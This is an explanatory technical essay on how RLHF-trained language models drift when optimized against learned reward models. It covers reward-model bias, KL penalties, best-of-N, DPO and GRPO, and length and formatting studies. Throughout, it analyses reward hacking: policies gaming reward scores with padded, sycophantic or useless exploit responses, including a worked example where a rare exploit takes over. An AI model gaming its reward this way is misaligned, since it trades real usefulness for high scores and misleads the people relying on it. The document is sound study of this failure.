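# Where RLHF policies drift when optimized against learned reward models

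## What does it mean for an RLHF policy to drift?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and expresses the prediction as a score. Further training then pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) set out this method for language models, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

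Developers have since moved much of this training to tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. They still use learned preferences for tasks where no program can do that, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) gives clinical counselling and creative writing as examples.

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model that produces the answers. Training it against a reward model also changes those answers in unintended ways. They may get longer, use more bullet points, agree more readily with the user, or sound more confident than they should. Here, "drift" means such changes in the policy.

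### Preference data and the reward model

Reward models are trained on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the one a rater preferred. Raters find it easier to compare responses than to grade them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, observes that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two is better. But the labels are still noisy. In the summarization project, the team trained its labelers and answered their questions in a shared chat room, yet labelers agreed with the researchers on only about 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on about 73%.

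To get from choices to scores, the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

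Here $y_w$ is the response that wins the comparison and $y_l$ the one that loses. Equal scores give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs, which makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model. This loss depends only on the difference between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference, so a raw score of 4 means nothing on its own.

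A label also records a choice without the reason for it. Zhao imagines a medical question with two answers, one cautious and open about uncertainty, the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. The rater picks the cautious one, perhaps for the caveat, the general tone of care, or just the extra detail. The reward model has to learn from many such pairs how much credit each feature deserves, and it can get this wrong while still predicting most labels correctly.

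### Optimizing against the score

Optimization starts from the reference policy, normally a model that has already learned to imitate human-written demonstrations. The standard objective pays for high scores and charges for moving away from that starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

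The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the new policy's own responses. For example, if the new policy assigns zero probability to responses that made up half of the reference policy's probability, and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats. Each nat lowers the training objective by the weight $\beta$, so $1/\beta$ measures the optimization pressure.

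Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason holds only if those training responses came from the reference policy or one similar to it.

The objective has a closed-form solution, but nobody can compute it over all possible texts, so training approaches it in steps. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses, scores them and shifts the policy toward the better ones, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

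Best-of-N needs no further training of the policy. It samples N responses from the reference policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N optimizes harder for reward, as a larger $1/\beta$ does in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the resulting KL divergence as $\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$, which is about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Because best-of-N only selects among responses that the reference policy already produces, it is a convenient way to study a reward model separately from the effects of a training algorithm.

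Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the solution of the KL-penalized objective also works backwards: any policy is the optimal one for some reward, and up to a constant for each prompt that reward is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

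A response has a high implicit reward exactly when the policy makes it much more likely than the reference policy did. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the labelled pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, more strongly when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Basic DPO never samples from the policy during training, so the policy's behaviour on responses unlike the labelled ones is extrapolated from them, much as a reward model's scores are.

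### Three distributions, and drift between two of them

This section distinguishes three sets of responses: the labelled responses, which raters compared; the reference policy's responses; and the responses the optimized policy produces, known as the policy-induced distribution.

Textbook accounts often treat the labelled responses as if the reference policy had generated them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), for instance, assume this for every labelled pair in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But Stiennon and colleagues drew the summaries they sent to raters from the current policy, the initial policy, the original human authors and various baselines. Rafailov and colleagues note that people like to reuse public preference datasets, and that the model that generated the responses may not be available. When the labelled responses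 come from other sources, KL divergence from the reference policy is a poor guide to distance from the data. A policy can be many nats from the reference policy and still produce responses similar to thousands that raters have judged, or it can stay close to a reference policy whose own responses the dataset hardly covers.

Nor does KL divergence give a direction. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise it without affecting reward at all, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially on a small KL budget. Drift needs a measure tied to something a reader could notice. Take any feature $f$ that one can compute or judge from a response: its length in words, whether it contains a list, whether it endorses the user's stated opinion. The drift in $f$ is the difference in its average between the optimized policy and the reference policy on the same prompts:

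$$\Delta_f = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)} f(x,y) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)} f(x,y)\Big]$$

Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model for 200 steps against a reward model built on psychologists' preferences, and the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel run on short stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The researchers note that a single reply opening with "Okay" is harmless. The problem appears only across many replies, so a reader who saw one conversation would miss it.

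Drift in this sense can be good or bad. Stiennon's policies learned to write longer summaries, which was partly an improvement because a longer summary can cover more of the post. After the team controlled for length, the preference for its models' summaries over the human ones fell by about 5 percentage points, but raters still chose those of the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time. A bias in the reward model also does not by itself show that the policy has drifted. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that any response property that goes with higher learned reward can become more common under optimization, but that the size of the increase depends on the whole response distribution and has to be measured.

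Drift becomes harmful when the learned reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. This is called overoptimization. Stiennon and colleagues observed it early. Light optimization improved their summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. In the counselling run, the policy's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 while its reward kept rising. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy really has become better at earning the score, but the score no longer reflects the goal. Earning high scores with responses that do not serve the purpose is commonly called "reward hacking".

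### Two explanations

The score diverges from the goal because the learned reward can be written as true quality plus an error, $\hat r(x,y) = u(x,y) + e(x,y)$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets up the problem this way, up to a sign. Optimizing $\hat r$ means optimizing $u$ and $e$ together, which favors responses with positive errors wherever they occur. Researchers disagree about where that is.

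According to the sparse-data explanation, the reward model is accurate where labelled pairs are plentiful and unreliable where they are rare. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the policy replies with a mock laboratory report, with a hypothesis about tannins, a table of imaginary trials, and a signed certificate that the shirt is clean. No rater has ever compared anything like it, but the reward model still scores it, and the score happens to be high. A second reward model, fitted to the same pairs from a different random start, might well have scored it low. Where data is sparse, scores can be too high or too low, but optimization favors the responses whose scores are too high.

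According to the systematic-bias explanation, the reward model already scores familiar kinds of responses incorrectly before any optimization begins. Asked about the same shirt, the policy compliments the question, gives six bulleted steps, two of which repeat the others, and offers further help. The preference data contain thousands of answers like this. A rater would prefer three plain sentences with the same advice, but the reward model scores the bulleted version higher, and it makes the same mistake on many such pairs.

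Stiennon and colleagues measured a mistake of this kind. They had labelers improve summaries with minimal edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

A reward model overvalues a feature if it favors that feature more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) rewrote ordinary answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared reward models' preferences with those of a majority of three human judges. The models and judges disagreed in only about 15% of pairs for list formatting, because people mostly chose the lists too, but in more than half for jargon and for vagueness. The human comparison used 100 pairs per feature and exaggerated text, so it establishes the direction of these biases better than their size in ordinary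 use.

Human judges can be wrong as well. Gao and colleagues separate the gap between the reward model and the human labels from the gap between those labels and what people really want. Their example of the second gap is a robot hand that learned to make its raters think it was grasping a ball. A reward model that matched those raters' judgments perfectly would repeat their mistake.

How one explains drift affects how one tries to fix it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias and distribution shift as separate sources of error. Its remedies for verbosity bias are length-controlled evaluation and style-specific labels, and its remedies for distribution shift are repeated data collection and adversarial prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) likewise finds, in a theoretical analysis, that labelling responses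 closer to the policy's own can reduce the error caused by distribution shift.

The two can also combine, as in this example about length. Suppose the labelled answers run from 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones really are better. The reward model learns to favour length, which is correct within that range. The policy then writes 900-word answers, where extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues use almost this example for failure outside the training data. They also use length to illustrate a failure that can happen without leaving the training data. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may credit the length, and selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no more informative.

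Ackermann and colleagues formalize the combination. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the labelled responses generally differs from the version that best fits the policy's later ones, even with unlimited data from the original source. A reward model flexible enough to match human preferences everywhere would avoid this problem given unlimited data, but with finite datasets, thin coverage can do harm by itself. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) links the two problems causally, attributing a reward model's failure when the policy's responses change to its reliance on spurious features such as length.

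Researchers differ on which matters more. Gao and colleagues expected failure outside the training distribution to account for most of the eventual decline in quality, but this was their interpretation of their curves, and they did not test it separately. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead names spurious correlations in the training data, such as those with length, formatting cues and sycophantic agreement, as a primary cause.

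## What decides the direction of the drift?

If training found the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the drift in any feature would depend on what the reference policy already produces and how the reward model scores it. The preference data would matter only through those scores. An error from sparse data would have the same effect on the policy as an error from systematic bias if both raised the scores of the same responses by the same amount.

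### The optimal policy as a reweighting

Fix a prompt $x$, and define a policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$, the average weight under the reference policy, makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check that this policy is optimal, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, and put that into the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$. The reference policy cancels, leaving

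$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, and *EXACT* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.

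Because $Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, the odds between any two responses change by a factor of $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference in their rewards. At $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a gap of 20 multiplies them by 485 million.

### When a feature becomes more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turned this formula into a rule about behaviour. They were studying agreement with users' false beliefs, but the rule holds for any bounded feature $f$. Under the optimal policy, the average of $f$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[f e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Subtract the reference policy's average, put both over the denominator $Z$, and the numerator is a covariance:

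$$\Delta_f(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[f e^{r/\beta}] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[f]\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]}{Z(x)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(f,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

So a feature becomes more common on a prompt exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponential weight among the reference policy's responses to that prompt. The overall drift is the average of these changes over prompts, so it can be positive even if the feature becomes rarer on many of them.

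Under this rule, a feature can drift even if the reward model gives it no credit. Suppose a reward model gives credit only for worked examples, and the reference policy's answers with worked examples are also longer. Optimization will then make answers longer.

For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance splits into two factors. Let $p$ be the share of reference responses with the feature, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights $e^{r/\beta}$ among responses with and without it. Then

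$$\Delta_f(x) = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

The sign of the drift depends only on $m_1 - m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the feature under the reference policy. It is 0.25 when half the responses have the feature, about 0.01 when one in a hundred does, and zero when all or none do. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization has almost nothing to amplify when a model is confident of the right answer regardless of what the user believes. That protection holds only while $m_1$ stays moderate, because optimization multiplies the feature's odds by $m_1/m_0$, and a large enough ratio can make even a very rare feature common.

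When the pressure $1/\beta$ is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the rule simplifies to a gap in mean reward:

$$\Delta_f(x) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(f, r) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

Here $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the mean rewards with and without the feature. If 10% of responses contain a list, and those responses score 1 point higher on average, then a pressure of 0.25 raises that share by about $0.25 \times 0.09$, or 2.25 percentage points.

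Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested this version in real training runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They retrained a reward model to give more or less credit for headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They computed each feature's covariance with the change in reward on samples from the current policy, and fixed their forecasts before the runs began. After 200 steps, all 20 changes whose forecast had a consistent sign had gone in the forecast direction. The forecasts explained 82% of the measured change in formatting and length. These figures exclude two of the eight edited reward models, under which many responses hit the length limit.

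The team compared this with a forecast based on how much a response's score fell when they deleted a feature from it, which measures what the reward model rewards directly. That forecast explained only 50% of the change. Nearly all of the gap between the two forecasts came from length, where the deletion-based forecast explained 7% of the change and the covariance explained 84%. Responses with headers tended to be longer, so when a reward model gave more credit for headers, longer responses scored higher and length increased too.

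### The best-of-N version

Best-of-N follows a similar rule with a different weight. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. Ignoring ties, $y$ wins if the other $N-1$ samples all score lower, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, and any of the $N$ samples could be the winner. Shapira and colleagues obtain

$$\Delta_f(x) = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(f,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

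This describes the sampling procedure itself, so it does not depend on any training run reaching its optimum.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-N is also the optimum of a KL-penalized objective, with $\log U$ in place of the reward (apart from a correction for ties) and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. Only a response's rank matters, so raising the top score from 2 to 20 changes nothing if the order stays the same. The paper's exact formula also shows that best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by at most $N$. The exponential weight has no such limit, because it grows with the reward.

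### Why strong pressure can reverse the drift

As $1/\beta$ grows, the averages $m_1$ and $m_0$ depend less on typical responses and more on the few with the highest rewards. Normally distributed rewards show how this can reverse the drift. For a group of responses with mean reward $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\log m = \frac{\mu}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

The effect of the mean reward grows in proportion to the optimization pressure, $1/\beta$, and the effect of the variance grows with the square of that pressure. Suppose answers with lists have a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while other answers have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Weak pressure makes lists more common. Beyond $1/\beta = 0.5$, lists are rarer than they were under the reference policy, because the best of the other answers score higher than almost any list. Reward errors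 with heavier tails than the normal distribution can make the high-reward tail matter even more.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that, at any pressure, the average of a feature changes with $1/\beta$ at a rate equal to the feature's covariance with reward under the policy at that pressure. The covariance under the reference policy therefore gives only the initial direction. Wang and colleagues saw the covariance change during training in some runs where they had reduced the reward model's credit for formatting. After 400 steps, it had grown to about twice its initial value at $\beta = 0.02$ and had changed sign at $\beta = 0.005$.

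### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. Just under 90% are plain text, with a reward of 0. Another 10% contain a list and get a reward of 1. One in a million is an exploit, a useless response that the reward model happens to score at 20. At $1/\beta = 0.5$ the weighted shares are:

- plain: $0.9 \times e^{0} = 0.900$
- lists: $0.1 \times e^{0.5} = 0.165$
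- exploit: $10^{-6} \times e^{10} = 0.022$

They sum to $Z = 1.087$, and dividing by $Z$ gives the new shares. The KL cost is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]/\beta - \log Z$. The same calculation at other pressures gives:

| $1/\beta$ | Plain | Lists | Exploit | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.01% | 0.13 | 0.004 |
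| 0.5 | 82.8% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.06% | 99.8% | 19.95 | 13.8 |

At $1/\beta = 0.25$, the weak-pressure formula predicts 12.25% lists, close to the exact 12.5%. At $1/\beta = 1$, it predicts 19%, but the exact share is 0.06%. The exact share peaks at about 15.3% near $1/\beta = 0.54$ and falls below its original 10% at about $1/\beta = 0.68$, even though lists still score 1 and plain answers still score 0.

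The exploit takes over so suddenly because it improves the objective only once the penalty falls below the reward gain. Turning every answer into a one-in-a-million response raises the reward by about 20 but uses $\log 10^6 \approx 13.8$ nats, each of which lowers the objective by $\beta$. The gain exceeds the penalty when $13.8\,\beta$ is less than 20, or $1/\beta$ is above roughly 0.69.

An accuracy check on the reference policy's responses would not reveal the danger. If the exploit is really worth no more than a plain answer, and the other scores are correct, the reward model's mean squared error on those responses is 0.0004. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a similar case. In their model, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of reference responses are bad, with a true reward 1 point below the good ones, but the judge scores them higher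 by a margin $\gamma$. The judge's mean squared error is $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)^2$, which is small when $\varepsilon$ is small. Yet bad responses outnumber good ones in the optimal policy as soon as

$$\frac{1}{\beta} > \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 1% bad responses and a margin of 1, the mean squared error is 0.04 and the threshold is about 4.6. Making the bad responses a hundred times rarer only doubles the threshold.

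Best-of-64 returns a plain answer only if all 64 samples are plain, which has a probability of $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%. It returns the exploit whenever a sample contains it, but the chance of that is about 64 in a million, or one prompt in 15,600. About 99.9% of the output is lists. It would take about 690,000 samples per prompt to have an even chance of finding the exploit.

The difference also doesn't come from best-of-64 staying closer to the reference policy. Its KL divergence from that policy is about 2.3 nats here (the usual formula gives 3.2, but that is an upper bound when responses tie). Best-of-4 is a fairer comparison, because its KL divergence of 0.22 nats is close to that of the exponential optimum at $1/\beta = 0.5$. With best-of-4, 34% of responses are lists and four in a million are exploits. The exponential optimum produces less than half as many lists, but 2% of its responses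 are exploits.

This contrasts with theoretical results that make the two methods look nearly interchangeable. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N approaches the KL-constrained optimum in a limit where N grows exponentially with response length. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that such results need bounded rewards and regularity assumptions. These results describe a limit, so the two methods can still differ greatly at N = 64 when a rare response has an extreme reward.

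### Where the scoring error lies

The covariance rule also applies to true quality, since quality is a feature of a response. Under weak optimization pressure, average quality rises if quality covaries positively with the learned reward among the reference policy's responses, and falls if the covariance is negative.

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) works through an example with five possible outputs and two faulty reward functions. The most common output has a base probability of 50% and a true quality of 0. Two rare outputs, with base probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%, have true qualities of 0.4 and 0.1. One reward function overrates the two rare outputs, and the other overrates the common one. Wahi compares exponential reweighting, best-of-N, and a restricted family of policies that can shift probability in only one direction and by a limited amount. The restricted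 family stands in for prompt editing.

When the errors affect the rare outputs, quality and learned reward have a positive covariance, so optimization helps at first. Average quality starts at 0.31. Exponential reweighting raises it to 0.67, but it falls to 0.40 at the strongest pressure Wahi tried. Best-of-N reaches 0.68 at N = 8, then declines toward 0.10 as the worst of the overrated outputs is selected more often. The restricted family ends at 0.60 because it cannot concentrate on that output.

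When the error is on the common output, the covariance is negative. Reweighting and best-of-N both lower quality from the start, and the restricted family does no better, ending at 0.04. Limiting how far a method can move from the starting policy protected against an error far from that policy, but not against one on an output that was already common. The probabilities and scores are invented, so they are not evidence of how often either case occurs in practice.

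The same paper shows that KL divergence doesn't measure the direction of drift, using an example with three outputs that are equally good and initially equally likely. The reward model overrates one of them by 1. A policy that moves 0.28 nats from the initial policy, away from the overrated output, has an average scoring error of 0.15. A policy that moves only 0.013 nats, but toward that output, has an average error of 0.40. A KL limit still caps the increase in average error. If the reward model's errors span a range $M$, a policy $d$ nats from the initial one can increase the average error by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$.

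An overrated feature that is common in the reference policy's responses should start to spread with even slight optimization. An overrated response that the reference policy almost never gives should have little effect until optimization passes some threshold, and then spread quickly. This matters for the dispute between the sparse-data and systematic-bias explanations because a late, sudden decline does not prove that the preference data was sparse. A kind of response can be rare for the reference policy but common in the data.

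### What real training reaches

The exploit takes over the exact optimum at $1/\beta = 1$, but training uses only sampled responses, so a run might never find the exploit. Wang and colleagues prepared the starting policies for their experiments by training for 600 steps with 512 responses per step, or about 307,000 responses. A run of that size would have roughly a one-in-four chance of sampling a one-in-a-million response at least once.

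Sampling a rewarded behavior once may not be enough for a policy to learn it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on a puzzle game in which the usual tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. They controlled how often the models tried the switch before reinforcement learning began. Their version of GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, so they counted the groups expected to include at least one attempt that switched and won. A run had even odds of learning to switch with about 35 such groups over the whole run, and a one-in-ten chance with about 10.

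None of the 90 runs with the lowest initial rates of switching learned the switch. Because the usual tool kept earning rewards, training reduced the switch's small initial probability by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned with the original amount. The game rewards correct play and involves no learned reward model, and the threshold of 35 is specific to this setting. But an exploit that is rare at the start of training faces the same obstacle.

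Training has two advantages over a single round of best-of-N. First, its gains compound, because a response that becomes slightly more likely turns up more often in the next batch. Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-N to the output of best-of-N is equivalent to best-of-$N^2$. Twenty exact rounds of best-of-2, each starting from the previous result, are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,048,576, which would return the exploit about 65% of the time. Second, a trained policy generalizes. In one of the puzzle runs, the model never tried the switch on one of the nine kinds of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the habit from the others. Similarly, a policy could reach an exploit it has never sampled if more common responses that share some of the exploit's features also score well.

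Training also tends to stop well short of the optimum. Wang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.005$ with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of about 1. At the exact optimum, a reward gap of one standard deviation would multiply the odds between two responses by $e^{200}$. The first-order formula for the optimum gives a shift in features of 200 times their covariance with the change in reward, but after 200 steps they had moved by only 41 to 49 times that covariance. In longer runs, the early speed of the drift did not depend on $\beta$, and raising the pressure fourfold less than doubled the eventual change in formatting. The covariance therefore predicted the direction of the drift well in these runs, but $1/\beta$ overstated its size.

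The choice of algorithm changes the optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO does not lead to the exponential formula, because it divides rewards by their spread within each group and its penalty acts like a KL divergence from the reference policy to the new one, the reverse of the usual direction. With groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters, so a response with a reward of 20 gains no more from beating a plain answer than a response with a reward of 1. The direction of drift seems less sensitive to the choice of algorithm. When Wang and colleagues repeated their test with GRPO, after dividing rewards by their spread on each prompt, all 22 consistent forecasts had the right sign.

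Finally, a language model may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. Maximizing the objective then means finding the policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ among those the model can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in this case a small $\beta$ pushes the model toward a handful of outputs, because it can easily learn to produce one successful answer word for word. So the policy may settle on a single list template, even where $\pi^*$ would keep many kinds of list.

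## How much of the reward gain is length and formatting?

Length is the easiest feature to track during training, because a program can count tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Early RLHF papers reported that answers grew longer and mostly attributed this to PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the reward gain would remain without the extra length.

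### Length in three PPO runs

The team trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, human raters compared long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, with the more upvoted answer labeled as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse, so the labels come from the prompts rather than human comparisons.

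| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in the preference data (tokens) | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Mean length, reference policy | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
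| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

After PPO, the average answer was longer than the average labelled answer on every dataset, by 36% on WebGPT, 9% on Stack and 109% on RLCD. These averages do not show how rare such long answers were in the labelled data. On WebGPT, the policy's answers started well below the typical labelled length, so at least part of the growth was within the range of lengths common in the labelled data. On RLCD, the reference policy's answers were already longer on average than the labelled ones.

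Length limits distort these figures. The team cut test answers off at 256 tokens, so an average of 257 on Stack means nearly every answer reached the limit. During WebGPT training the limit was 156 tokens, and the policy never received reward for longer answers. Its average of 230 at test time suggests it had learned to keep writing until it was cut off.

To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from both policies into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket $b$ they subtracted the reference policy's mean reward from the trained policy's, then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by its number of answers $n_b$ out of $n$:

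$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{ref}}\big)$$

On WebGPT, mean reward rose by 0.82, but among answers of similar length it rose by only 0.02, or 2% of the total.

The 2% is a rough estimate because the two policies' answers hardly overlapped in length on WebGPT or Stack. The team therefore ran PPO again with the KL weight $\beta$ raised from 0.04 to 0.12, which kept WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's share may be high partly because the length limit left its reference policy little room to write more.

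The measure also attributes to length any gain from the content that a longer answer adds, such as a second relevant reason. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, a WebGPT question, the reference policy answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the answer was seven sentences long, covered safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Some of the added text is new information and some is padding, and the bucket method cannot separate the two.

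### A reward based only on length

In a second experiment, the team replaced the learned reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is the target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Training still included the KL penalty, and a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared each policy's answers with the reference policy's. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The length-only policy did slightly better on the other two datasets, winning 59% against 58% on Stack and 64% against 63% on RLCD.

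Simulated annotators may favor long answers, but they were not simply counting tokens. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples from the reference policy averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy's answers grew to 167 tokens, but its win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetition, which is unlikely under the reference policy, so the policy has to reach its target length by adding content. The learned reward models did better than the length formula only on WebGPT, and only by two points, which reflects badly on them. But the experiment also suggests that training for length can improve answers.

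### Data, reward model or optimizer?

The team next tried to stop the growth in length at different points in the pipeline. In the optimizer, they raised the KL weight, left long samples out of the updates, subtracted a penalty for length, and rescaled the rewards. Most of these changes made answers shorter than standard PPO's, but never as short as the reference policy's, and the final reward was always lower. With the length penalty, training failed on WebGPT and Stack.

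Whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward model. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so a reward model trained on judgments of harmlessness can favor short answers. The team trained one whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not make answers longer.

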